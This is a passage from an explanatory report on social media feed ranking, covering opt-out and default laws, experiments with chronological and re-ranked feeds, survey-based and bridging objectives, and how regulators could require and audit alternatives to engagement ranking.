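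Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but a lasting default saves the user from having to find it again on every visit. In the chips model, this lets the considered self decide once, before the feed is open and the impulsive self takes over. The law also requires platforms to keep the switch easy to find, which helps people leave the ranked feed but makes it just as easy for the impulsive self to go back.

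GeekRadar points out that limiting a feed to followed accounts determines whose posts appear but not how the platform orders them. Suppose the brother follows his friend and the person who started the heated argument, but not the maker of the extreme-diet video. The diet video disappears from his feed. If the newest posts come first, his friend's photo has a fair chance of leading. If the platform orders posts by predicted engagement, the argument still leads, with 1.45 to the photo's 0.50, because the ranking objective has not changed.

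The ministerial rules could settle this by requiring date order. They will also specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

The rules will also need to cover people who ignore the notification. The Greens wanted an opt-in system, in which a platform would need explicit consent before showing anyone an algorithmic feed, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. The Act instead requires an option to turn the algorithm off, so people who dismiss the notification will probably keep the ranked feed. On most apps, they could easily be the majority of users.

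### The UK's plans for 16- and 17-year-olds

A default needs no decision from the user, so the UK's plans for older teenagers could affect more of the people they cover. Under the government's July proposal, apps would have an overnight curfew and less infinite scrolling from spring 2027 unless the teenager changed the settings (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens*). The government also promised in July to switch off "continuously personalised" feeds, but ministers left this promise out of their December announcement.

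The July promise probably remains government policy without legal force. Ministers haven't publicly withdrawn it, and its absence from an announcement about under-16s doesn't mean they have abandoned it. But the rules they put before Parliament in December concern the under-16 ban, and those for older teenagers are still to come. If the draft rules for older teenagers omit personalised feeds, ministers will have dropped the promise.

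The phrase "continuously personalised" in those rules leaves it unclear whether the default removes personalisation or only the endless supply of posts. If it removes personalisation, the recommender can't use the brother's history to find what he can't stop watching. If it removes only the endless supply, he could get the same posts in the same order, thirty at a time.

He could also change the settings back himself. New York and California require a parent's consent before a minor gets a personalised feed, which makes their default harder to undo. The UK approach has the merit of treating a seventeen-year-old as nearly an adult, but its effect depends on how many seventeen-year-olds leave the settings alone.

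### Do people use these choices?

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Platforms don't routinely publish how many people use it, so after more than three years there is still little public evidence on take-up.

In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram had offered a feed without profiling, but the apps went back to the ranked feed when people reopened them or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to reach and to make it last. Low take-up of the earlier version would therefore be weak evidence of how many people wanted an unranked feed, because the apps kept switching back even those who chose it.

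Instagram's protections for teenagers give a rough idea of how much defaults matter. In April 2025 Meta announced that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the restrictions that its Teen Accounts apply automatically. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram were using parental supervision at the end of 2022, when families had to set it up themselves. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tools do different things and children under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the Teen Account settings. A UK default that seventeen-year-olds can switch off without a parent's permission would presumably retain fewer than 97% of them, perhaps far fewer if they can restore the ranked feed with one tap.

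### What happens when researchers change the feed

Chronological feeds reduce use. The best-known test is reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with Meta to give some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook, and about a tenth less on Instagram, than users with the ranked feed.

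On Facebook, people saw fewer uncivil posts, but on both platforms they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so its ranked feed may have shown fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than usual. The study tested adults on feeds that are now six years old, so it is better evidence that ranking holds attention than of how an opt-out would affect a teenager in 2027.

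A later experiment on X suggests that switching off the ranking may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 US users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, and some of their political views shifted to the right. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off.

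An opt-out that limits a feed to followed accounts can still reflect the recommender's earlier suggestions. If a girl has followed a dozen diet influencers that the recommender showed her over two years, switching to followed accounts at 16 still gives her a feed full of diet influencers. She would also need to unfollow them or start a new account.

Removing autoplay also seems to reduce viewing. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) tested this with 76 US Netflix users and found significant falls in both daily viewing and session length. The sample was small, and Netflix isn't a social feed, where videos last seconds and users swipe to the next one. There is even less evidence on infinite scroll alone, because platforms rarely let outsiders remove one feature while keeping the rest of the feed constant.

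In the chips model, a modest fall in use could make the user much better off. With the values used earlier, a feed with a moreishness of *p* = 0.8 produced an average session of nine items that was worth 1 to the user. If removing autoplay lowered *p* to 0.5 without any change to the ranking weights, the average session would fall to six items and be worth 4. The platform would lose a third of its engagement.

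But the recommender would still be learning what increases engagement. Once the next video no longer starts by itself, the videos that do best are those that make people choose another one, for example with a cliffhanger or a provocative title. Over time, some of the fall in *p* could disappear. Experiments that last a few weeks, with a recommender trained mostly on people who still have autoplay, can't show how large this rebound would be if everybody lost it.

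### When do time limits work?

Time limits work reasonably well for people who choose them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave about 2,000 American adults an app that could limit their use of social media and similar apps. Those offered the limits cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants set the limits themselves and had volunteered for a study of phone use, so they may have been unusually keen to cut down.

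TikTok instead set a default. In 2023 it gave under-18s a daily limit of 60 minutes, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. The tool lowered average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky that NPR reported on in 2024. Teenagers reach the limit in the middle of a session, so they decide on impulse whether to continue. Limits may work largely because people choose them in advance, as the adults in the other experiment did.

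A limit that the user can't dismiss should do more. Only a parent can change Virginia's one-hour cap, and the 9pm curfew in the UK pilots seemed to help with sleep. The UK's planned curfew for older teenagers falls in between, because it would start automatically at a fixed time but users could switch it off. It should help at least those who were only half inclined to stay up. Like the other limits, it wouldn't change the order of the posts.

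### Could enough people switch to change the objective?

An opt-out can fully solve the problem for people who use it. If someone switches to a chronological feed and stays there, predicted engagement no longer determines what they see, and they don't have to wait for agreement on a better formula. Adults who like their ranked feeds can keep them. Governments also don't have to decide which posts should come first, which is the part of feed regulation most open to abuse.

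Supporters can also argue that switching would eventually pressure platforms to change their ranking. Suppose a platform earns 1,000 a year from users aged 16 and over, and each person who leaves the ranked feed brings in 20% less, close to the fall in time on Facebook. The company could redesign its ranking to make people happier with it, at a cost of 30 a year.

| | 5% of users would switch | 40% of users would switch |
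|---|---|---|
| Loss if the company keeps its ranking | 10 | 80 |
| Loss if it redesigns and nobody switches | 30 | 30 |
| Loss if it redesigns and 15% still switch | Not applicable | 60 |

Under these assumptions, the redesign is worthwhile only if it wins back more than 15% of all users. If 5% of users switch, the company does better to accept the losses, even if the redesign would win them all back. If 40% switch, the redesign pays for itself even if 15% still switch afterwards. The change would also affect people who post, because a provocative post aimed at strangers would lose much of its audience.

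A company has easier ways to win people back to its ranked feed than improving it. It can make the followed-accounts feed dull or slow, or remind people every week of what they are missing, so the rules on the default matter as much as the right to switch. An Australian rule that required only the option to switch would let most companies carry on as they are. If it also required companies to keep the user's choice, show posts in date order and not nag people to switch back, a better ranked feed would be one of the few attractive ways left to compete.

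Low take-up of opt-outs wouldn't prove that people are happy with engagement ranking. In the Twitter audit, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but disliked the political tweets the ranking chose. Such a user might reasonably keep the ranked feed because the alternative is worse. An opt-out lets them choose only between engagement ranking and no recommender, but they may want a recommender that responds to what they say they want.

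The opt-out's effect also depends on who uses it. People who already worry about their scrolling are probably the most likely to switch, and many of them will have some control over it. A seventeen-year-old who has never thought about it will stay on the engagement-ranked feed. The UK's default would apply to him automatically. Of the measures in this section, it therefore has the best chance of taking large numbers of teenagers out of engagement ranking, if ministers keep their promise on personalised feeds and ensure that the setting stays on.

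## What would a different ranking objective look like, and does it work?

A platform that keeps its recommender but ranks by something other than engagement needs a measure it can predict for every candidate post before the user sees it. Engagement is hard to replace because users produce it constantly without being asked.

Most alternatives that platforms and researchers have tried adjust the engagement formula or add to it. In the three-post example, that formula gave the heated argument a score of 1.45, the extreme-diet video 1.08 and the friend's photo 0.50.

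### Reweighting the same signals

The simplest change keeps the predictions and alters how much each one counts. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks and began to maximise a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Their review came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It draws heavily on leaked Facebook documents and on results from companies it doesn't name, which outsiders can't check. (Pinterest employees helped write it, but it attributes no experiment to Pinterest.)

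Facebook made a bigger change for political posts in 2021, when it removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they rank political and health posts differently from other posts.

X's recent changes concern replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' stated values, but the posts that X's ranking amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies seemed to explain much of the mismatch, although they made up only 6.8% of interactions. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and X then shows them more similar posts.

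In July 2026 X announced a change to show people more posts from mutuals (accounts that follow each other), which its head of product, Nikita Bier, called a "small tweak". Bier said that without it, replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). In August, after leaving the job, Bier said the reply prediction now counted 15 times as much for a friend's post, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media reports no data to support that claim.

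The public code contains a smaller boost. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when a mutual writes an original post. This quadruples the weight, so Bier may have confused adding 15 with multiplying by 15.

The difference matters in the three-post example. Suppose the photo comes from a mutual and the other two posts come from strangers. Multiplying the photo's comment weight by four raises its score to 1.10, just above the diet video but still below the argument. Multiplying it by 15 raises the score to 3.30 and puts the photo first. But if the mutual had written the heated argument, even the smaller boost would raise that post's score to 4.45. The boost favours whatever the user is likely to reply to, so users may end up arguing with friends instead of strangers.

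In November X began labelling posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to Mick, a labelled post gets no credit under X's code for the reaction it seeks, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code. X needed this second system because it had rewarded replies and people had learned to provoke them.

Dropping engagement from ranking altogether makes people use a platform less. Twitter has kept a random group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. They also saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher, perhaps because the ranked feed also used measures of quality.

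### Predicting survey answers

A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the prediction to the score. Suppose the new formula is

Score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(comment) + 20 × P(reshare) + 3 × P(worth their time)

with these invented predictions.

| Post | Engagement part | P(worth their time) | New score |
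|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2.60 |
| Heated argument | 1.45 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Extreme-diet video | 1.08 | 0.25 | 1.83 |

The photo now ranks first, but only because the new term has a large weight, which must be above 1.9 for the photo to overtake the argument. With a weight of 1, the argument would score 1.65, the diet video 1.33 and the photo 1.20, the same order as before.

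The predictions also have to be good enough to tell the posts apart. One platform at the workshop said its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be perfect. If a weak model predicted 0.45 for the photo, 0.35 for the argument and 0.36 for the diet video, the argument would again rank first, with a score of 2.50, even at a weight of 3.

The models are weak partly because answers are scarce. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the questionnaires get a click (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once never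 see it.

To stop the mass of clicks from drowning out the answers, Kuaishou trains a small separate set of parameters on them. It then adjusts the main model with a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that AI companies use to train chatbots on people's preferences. For a video *x*⁺ that satisfied the user and a video *x*⁻ that didn't, the standard method minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺) ) − log( π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻) ) ] )

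Here π is the model's probability of recommending a video, π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the model matches the reference, L is 0.69. If it doubles the probability of recommending the satisfying video and halves that of the other one, with β = 1, L falls to 0.22. Training lowers L, so it moves the model towards recommending what people say satisfied them. Kuaishou has deployed the system, and Li and colleagues report that it improved satisfaction in live tests and brought business gains.

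Meta did something similar on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified as matches, 48.3% were correct, and the new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

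This is good evidence that a large platform can use people's answers without losing engagement. But the survey prediction gives a video only a "modest boost", and it is based partly on the main model's engagement predictions. If a girl lingers on diet videos, the survey model may well predict that they interest her, and she might even say so herself. "Does this match your interests?" is a different question from "Are you glad you saw it?", and a girl who worries about her weight could rate an extreme-diet video highly on the first.

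According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms struggle to get survey answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar. But when Facebook added predicted answers to that question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

Platforms can also predict who would reject a post. Facebook tested a model trained on signals such as users tapping the X in a post's corner. In the test, reported in 2022, the model reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, and people said slightly more posts were worth their time.

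### When the survey becomes another engagement measure

In newer research, Meta chose a survey question because it predicted whether people would come back. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, asked Meta users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they were viewing. It compared about 64,000 answers with answers to two other questions, one about the user's interests and one about whether a video was worth their time. The question about returning predicted next-day visits best of the three. In a 14-day live test, ranking posts partly by predicted answers to that question improved engagement, retention and measures of content quality.

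In the model of the party guest and the potato chips, a guest who can't resist chips could truthfully say he is very likely to come back for more, while wishing he weren't. Someone could also plan to return to an app because all her friends are on it. Answers to the new question had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether videos were worth the user's time, so the two often agree. But when they disagree, a company that picks whichever question best predicts tomorrow's visits is choosing engagement.

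Bakhshi and colleagues have a reasonable defence. People tend to return to things they value, and a question about tomorrow may discourage tricks that annoy them today. Users with little history seemed to benefit most, since Meta could learn little from their clicks. The question is probably a better measure than likes, but it still serves the company's goal of bringing people back.

### Scoring the quality of a post

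Another approach gives each post the same score for every viewer. Paid raters, or software trained on their judgments, can supply the score. YouTube identifies sensational "tabloid" videos, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook. The score works like the graded harm penalty discussed earlier, except that a good score can also move a post up.

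A quality term matters most when engagement and quality conflict, and many people at the workshop said they often do. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement on average, even from people who later say they dislike them. Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that its most widely seen posts were more likely than average to be rated bad and less likely to be rated good.

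The two best company tests show why platforms might accept a short-term loss of engagement. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group of users randomly kept on the old design. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality signals, such as penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

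Someone has to define quality, though, and they can abuse that power. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can test survey wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the survey question "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but if Facebook decided to do it first and then found a survey to support it, users didn't really make that choice.

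### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people who are normally on opposite sides. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system that X uses to decide which user-written corrections to display under posts. In its basic form, the system predicts how helpful a given user will find a given note as

rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

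The first term, μ, is the average rating. The second is how generous this user usually is, and the third is how good the note seems to raters in general. The last term is a product that captures viewpoint. It raises the predicted rating when the user and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The system learns the values of *f* from the ratings, along whichever line divides raters most, without labels for who is on the left or right.

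The software chooses all these values to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on the *i* terms than on the *f* terms, so if shared viewpoint can explain a note's popularity, its quality score, i_note, stays low. X uses only i_note to decide which notes to display, and displays those that score highly.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all users are equally generous, and 80 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of +1 while the other 20 have −1.

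| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| i_note | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| f_note | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rating from the 80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Rating from the 20 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Ranks first by | Plain average | i_note |

The model ranks a note that both sides find fairly helpful above one that pleases only the majority, which would rank higher under a plain average. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen this way scored better for both helpfulness and correcting false information.

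This is harder to apply to a whole feed than to notes, because people rate notes for helpfulness but mostly just react to posts. A platform can use those reactions instead. In 2020 Facebook found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. For example, they involved less bullying.

In the three-post example, bridging would probably demote the argument, which one side likes and the other resents. It might not demote the diet video, because people of all political views like diet videos. The photo would have too few viewers for the method to score it. Bridging can also penalise a true post that one side dislikes, and it may favour bland ones. It is a promising way to reduce hostility, but much less so for addressing eating disorders.

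### Language models that re-rank the feed

Language models can judge a post's content, so researchers can now change a live feed without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) describes the best-known test, which recruited 1,256 American adults who used X. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed before it appeared, and a language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence.

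For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged to provide a baseline. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study, including comparison group | 727 | 529 |
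| Change in flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0–100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0–100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Two degrees of warmth is small, though it equals about three years of the long-run rise in partisan dislike among Americans. The symmetry between the two groups makes the result more convincing. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the post-experiment survey, so they were probably short-lived. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

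Time spent, likes and reshares did not change significantly. The flagged posts also got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Platforms may therefore be able to demote such posts without losing much engagement, at least for a week.

Other systems let users choose how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one, built by Kolluri and colleagues, that re-ranks a feed by any of 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. This comes closest to ranking by what users want on reflection. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers behind the study of X and values, worries about feeds that contain only people who share the user's values. A more basic problem for teenagers is that a girl with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more extreme diets, so her feed would still need a content filter.

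People may not bother to choose, either. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any ranking controls other than following accounts. A language model that accepts requests in plain language might help, but only if people are willing to write them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The biggest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five alternative ranking methods. The researchers chose three from the entries to a competition they ran and added two of their own. Their browser extension changed the feeds of adults on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The final sample of 9,386 people includes a control group that kept the normal ranking.

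| Method | What it did | Main results for this method |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect on polarisation |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | Polarisation down 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped in posts where liberals take conservative positions, or the reverse | Worse user experience, by 0.064 |
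| Diverse Approval | Swapped in political posts that a language model expected both parties to value | Less time on X |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable and politically varied sources | Polarisation down 0.044, worse user experience, by 0.068 |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms.

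The effect on polarisation is tiny and only just statistically significant, in a study with ten main outcomes. Responses fell from 16,823 at the first survey to 3,739 at the last, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. But the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people saw their ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably made the effect smaller. A browser extension also can't test whether the people who write posts would adapt if a platform changed everyone's ranking.

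Stray and colleagues also show that a feed can be better for society without being better for the person using it. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the worst effect on user experience. A platform that ranked by what each user says they want might never show those news stories. People who want a new objective have to decide whether it should serve the user or society. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks attractive partly because it reduced polarisation without clearly making the feed worse for users.

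### Optimising for results that take months

A platform could judge whole ranking formulas by how people are doing months later, instead of predicting reactions to each post. Companies normally decide whether to launch a change after testing it for a week or two. In tests that short, YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos looked like a mistake, and removing Facebook's clickbait penalties looked like an improvement.

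Longer tests fix this only if they measure the right thing. Most measure retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. In the chips model, a company that tracked retention for long enough would learn to keep its feed just below the level of moreishness that makes users quit, because sessions are longest there. Those sessions would be worth almost nothing to the user. Retention can also be high when people stay only because their friends do.

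A company could measure well-being directly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. The largest platforms could run experiments that large for a few major decisions a year, but not for every small change to a formula with hundreds of terms. Facebook compared its 2018 overhaul with the old ranking by surveying 100,000 people after six months, and found no difference in well-being.

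Narrower questions work better. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison by 2% but had no detectable effect on general well-being. A platform could therefore track specific bad experiences over months and use the results to set its ranking weights. This may be the most practical way to optimise for long-run outcomes, although it misses harms that nobody thought to ask about.

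### What do these changes cost?

Companies publish time spent or visits more readily than revenue, so the table gives those.

| Change | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, up after three months |
| Facebook Reels adds predicted survey answers | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| X feeds with fewer hostile political posts | No significant change over seven days |
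| Five methods in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, combined | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 |
| Twitter's long-term chronological feed | About 38% fewer posts seen a day |

Most of these losses are small. Participants in the earlier X experiment had the site open for an average of about 44 minutes a day, and half of them for under 20, so a change of a third of a minute is probably around 1 or 2%. If revenue followed watch time, YouTube temporarily lost about 0.5% of its revenue in that period. The contrast with the chronological feed suggests that personalisation brings in most of the extra use, and that a platform can change what it personalises for without losing much of that use.

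However, companies mostly publish tests that went well and rarely launch a change that loses them users, so most of their published results come from the range where improving the feed also increases retention. In the survey example, suppose retention peaks at a weight of 1 on "worth their time". The company will add the survey, announce that satisfaction has improved, and stop at 1. The heated argument will still rank above the photo, which needs a weight above 1.9 to lead.

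The tests by outside researchers are more reassuring here, because the researchers chose their methods without regard to profit and still found only small losses. But they changed the feeds of a few thousand people on computers, and the companies could respond to a loss in ways that a short experiment would not capture.

### How a new measure could fail

Engagement was a reasonably good sign of interest until platforms ranked posts by it and people began writing posts to attract it. People will have the same incentive to tailor their posts to any measure that replaces it.

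Surveys are harder to game than replies, because the platform picks at random which views get a question and a creator can't easily recruit fans to answer. But creators can still see which posts spread. If posts rank higher when they're predicted to satisfy viewers, some creators will fake rescues of stray dogs, which many viewers would sincerely call worth their time. Buttons such as "not interested" are easier to abuse, since organised groups can press them to bury a rival's posts. Some platforms cap these signals or give less weight to users who seem to be manipulating them.

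Ranking posts by cross-group approval gives people a reason to pose as members of the other side. Someone could run accounts that rate posts as conservatives would for a month, then use them to make a left-wing post appear to have support from both sides. Ranking by a language model's judgment rewards writing that the model misreads, so people might express hostility through sarcasm or coded phrases instead. Both systems would need continual maintenance, as X's labels for reply-bait do.

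A platform could require a post to do well on several measures to reach the top. A fake rescue video would pass the survey but might fail a quality check for staged content. A plain weighted sum doesn't guarantee that top posts do well on every measure, because enough engagement can offset low scores on all the others. Adding terms to the formula also makes it harder for people outside the company to tell which posts it ranks highly.

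### Would any of this help teenagers?

None of these experiments reports separate results for under-18s. Both browser-extension studies recruited adults, and Meta doesn't give the ages of its 10 million users. The main outcomes in the academic tests were political, so they provide little evidence about self-harm or lost sleep. The closest thing to a finding about minors is an unnamed platform's remark at the workshop that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it hard to improve their general well-being.

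A small average effect may also hide a large effect on some users. An average fall of 1% could be a fall of 10% for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Diet videos do little harm to most people, so a ranking change that protected girls at risk of an eating disorder might barely affect the average in a survey of all users.

YouTube researchers have worked on an objective better suited to this problem. In 2021, Singh and colleagues described a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user.

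Suppose 95 of every 100 teenagers see one extreme-diet video a day and the other five see 40. The average is about 2.95. Halving the number for the 95 would cut the average by 0.475, while cutting the other five from 40 to 32 would cut it by 0.40. Given those two options, a recommender that minimised the average would make the first change and leave the five at 40 a day. A recommender that minimised exposure among the most exposed 5% would make the second change. It would still need a reliable way to recognise harmful diet videos, but it wouldn't need the teenagers to fill in a survey or know that they had a problem.

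## How could a law require a different objective and check it?

The experiments on new ranking objectives relied on companies that chose to run them or on volunteers who installed a browser extension. A law would have to bind companies that expect to lose money by complying and know far more about their feeds than any inspector does. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and the European Union seems to have gone furthest in trying one.

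### Limiting what a feed may learn from

In September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the KIDS Act. Article 10 would require platforms to give "primary weight" to the stated preferences of users under 18 and to switch off, by default, recommendations based on implicit signals such as watch time, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes a weaker rule that would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals for children.

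Which post comes first could depend on which of those versions applies. Suppose the fourteen-year-old girl from the earlier example has ticked "friends" and "current affairs" as her interests. The table shows each post's engagement score, rescaled so that the heated argument gets 1, and an invented score for how well the post matches her interests.

| Post | Match with stated interests | Engagement | 60% match, 40% engagement |
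|---|---|---|---|
| Heated argument | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Friend's photo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Extreme-diet video | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The mixed formula gives most of the weight to what she said, but it also counts engagement and still ranks the argument first. If the platform has to drop the engagement part, the photo ranks first. Rijo's version of the proposal is probably more exact, because it goes through the text article by article.

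An inspector could check this rule without seeing any code. She could open 200 accounts with the same age and stated interests, then linger on diet videos with half of them and swipe past those videos with the other half. If the platform ignores viewing time, the two sets of feeds should differ only by chance. The week-long TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues found differences between accounts that such a test would easily detect.

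A company could get round the rule by asking "More like this?" while the girl is staring at a diet video, so that an impulsive tap counts as a stated preference. It could also keep the old objective and change only the inputs. For example, it could use adults' viewing data to learn which fitness videos are hardest to stop watching, then show those to every girl who ticks "fitness". The test accounts would not reveal this. Article 10 partly covers such workarounds, because it also forbids designs that exploit a minor's attention and requires platforms to evaluate their recommenders on quality, safety and mental health. Those clauses come closest to regulating the objective, but compliance with them is much harder to check.

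The EU's 2025 guidelines advise platforms not to rely on implicit signals for minors unless they have assessed whether doing so is in minors' best interests (A&L Goodbody, *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*). A new California law goes further for under-16s by banning personalised feeds and autoplay (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging it in federal court (Calvert, 2026, *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*).

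### Requiring long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of guidelines by researchers who work on recommenders, would require platforms to optimise their recommenders for "long-term user value" by default. The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief* (2025) defines this as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which is close to what the considered self wants in the chips model. The duty would cover adults too. A company could use any formula that served users well, even one that included viewing time.

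Any company can say it already does this, as YouTube did in the California case. *Better Feeds* therefore also proposes requiring platforms to run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor check them. Platforms would also have to publish samples of the posts that spread furthest, the posts that get the most engagement, and what people see in a typical session.

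A lighter law could require only that a company publish its ranking metrics, meaning the predictions in its formula, their weights, and the results it uses to decide whether to launch a change. Minnesota's disclosure law is a step in that direction. An auditor could re-rank a sample of posts with the published formula and see whether the order matches the real feed. But outsiders can learn little from a formula even when it is accurate. A term called "predicted satisfaction" could come from a model trained on viewing time, and X's published code depends on models and settings that X has kept private. Disclosure also leaves the company free to keep its objective, although courts and advertisers could use the published metrics against it.

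### A holdout test, step by step

Suppose a law requires a platform to replace engagement ranking for 16- and 17-year-olds with a ranking that is better for them. To test whether the new ranking is better, the platform keeps a random group of them on the old one for a year and moves the rest to the new one. An independent body then asks both groups the same questions. Because the groups differ only in how the platform ranks the posts they see, this test would isolate the effect of ranking.

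The question should be specific, such as "In the past month, did posts here make you feel worse about your body?" Let p₁ be the share who would say yes under the old ranking and p₂ the share under the new one. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The shares in the table are invented.

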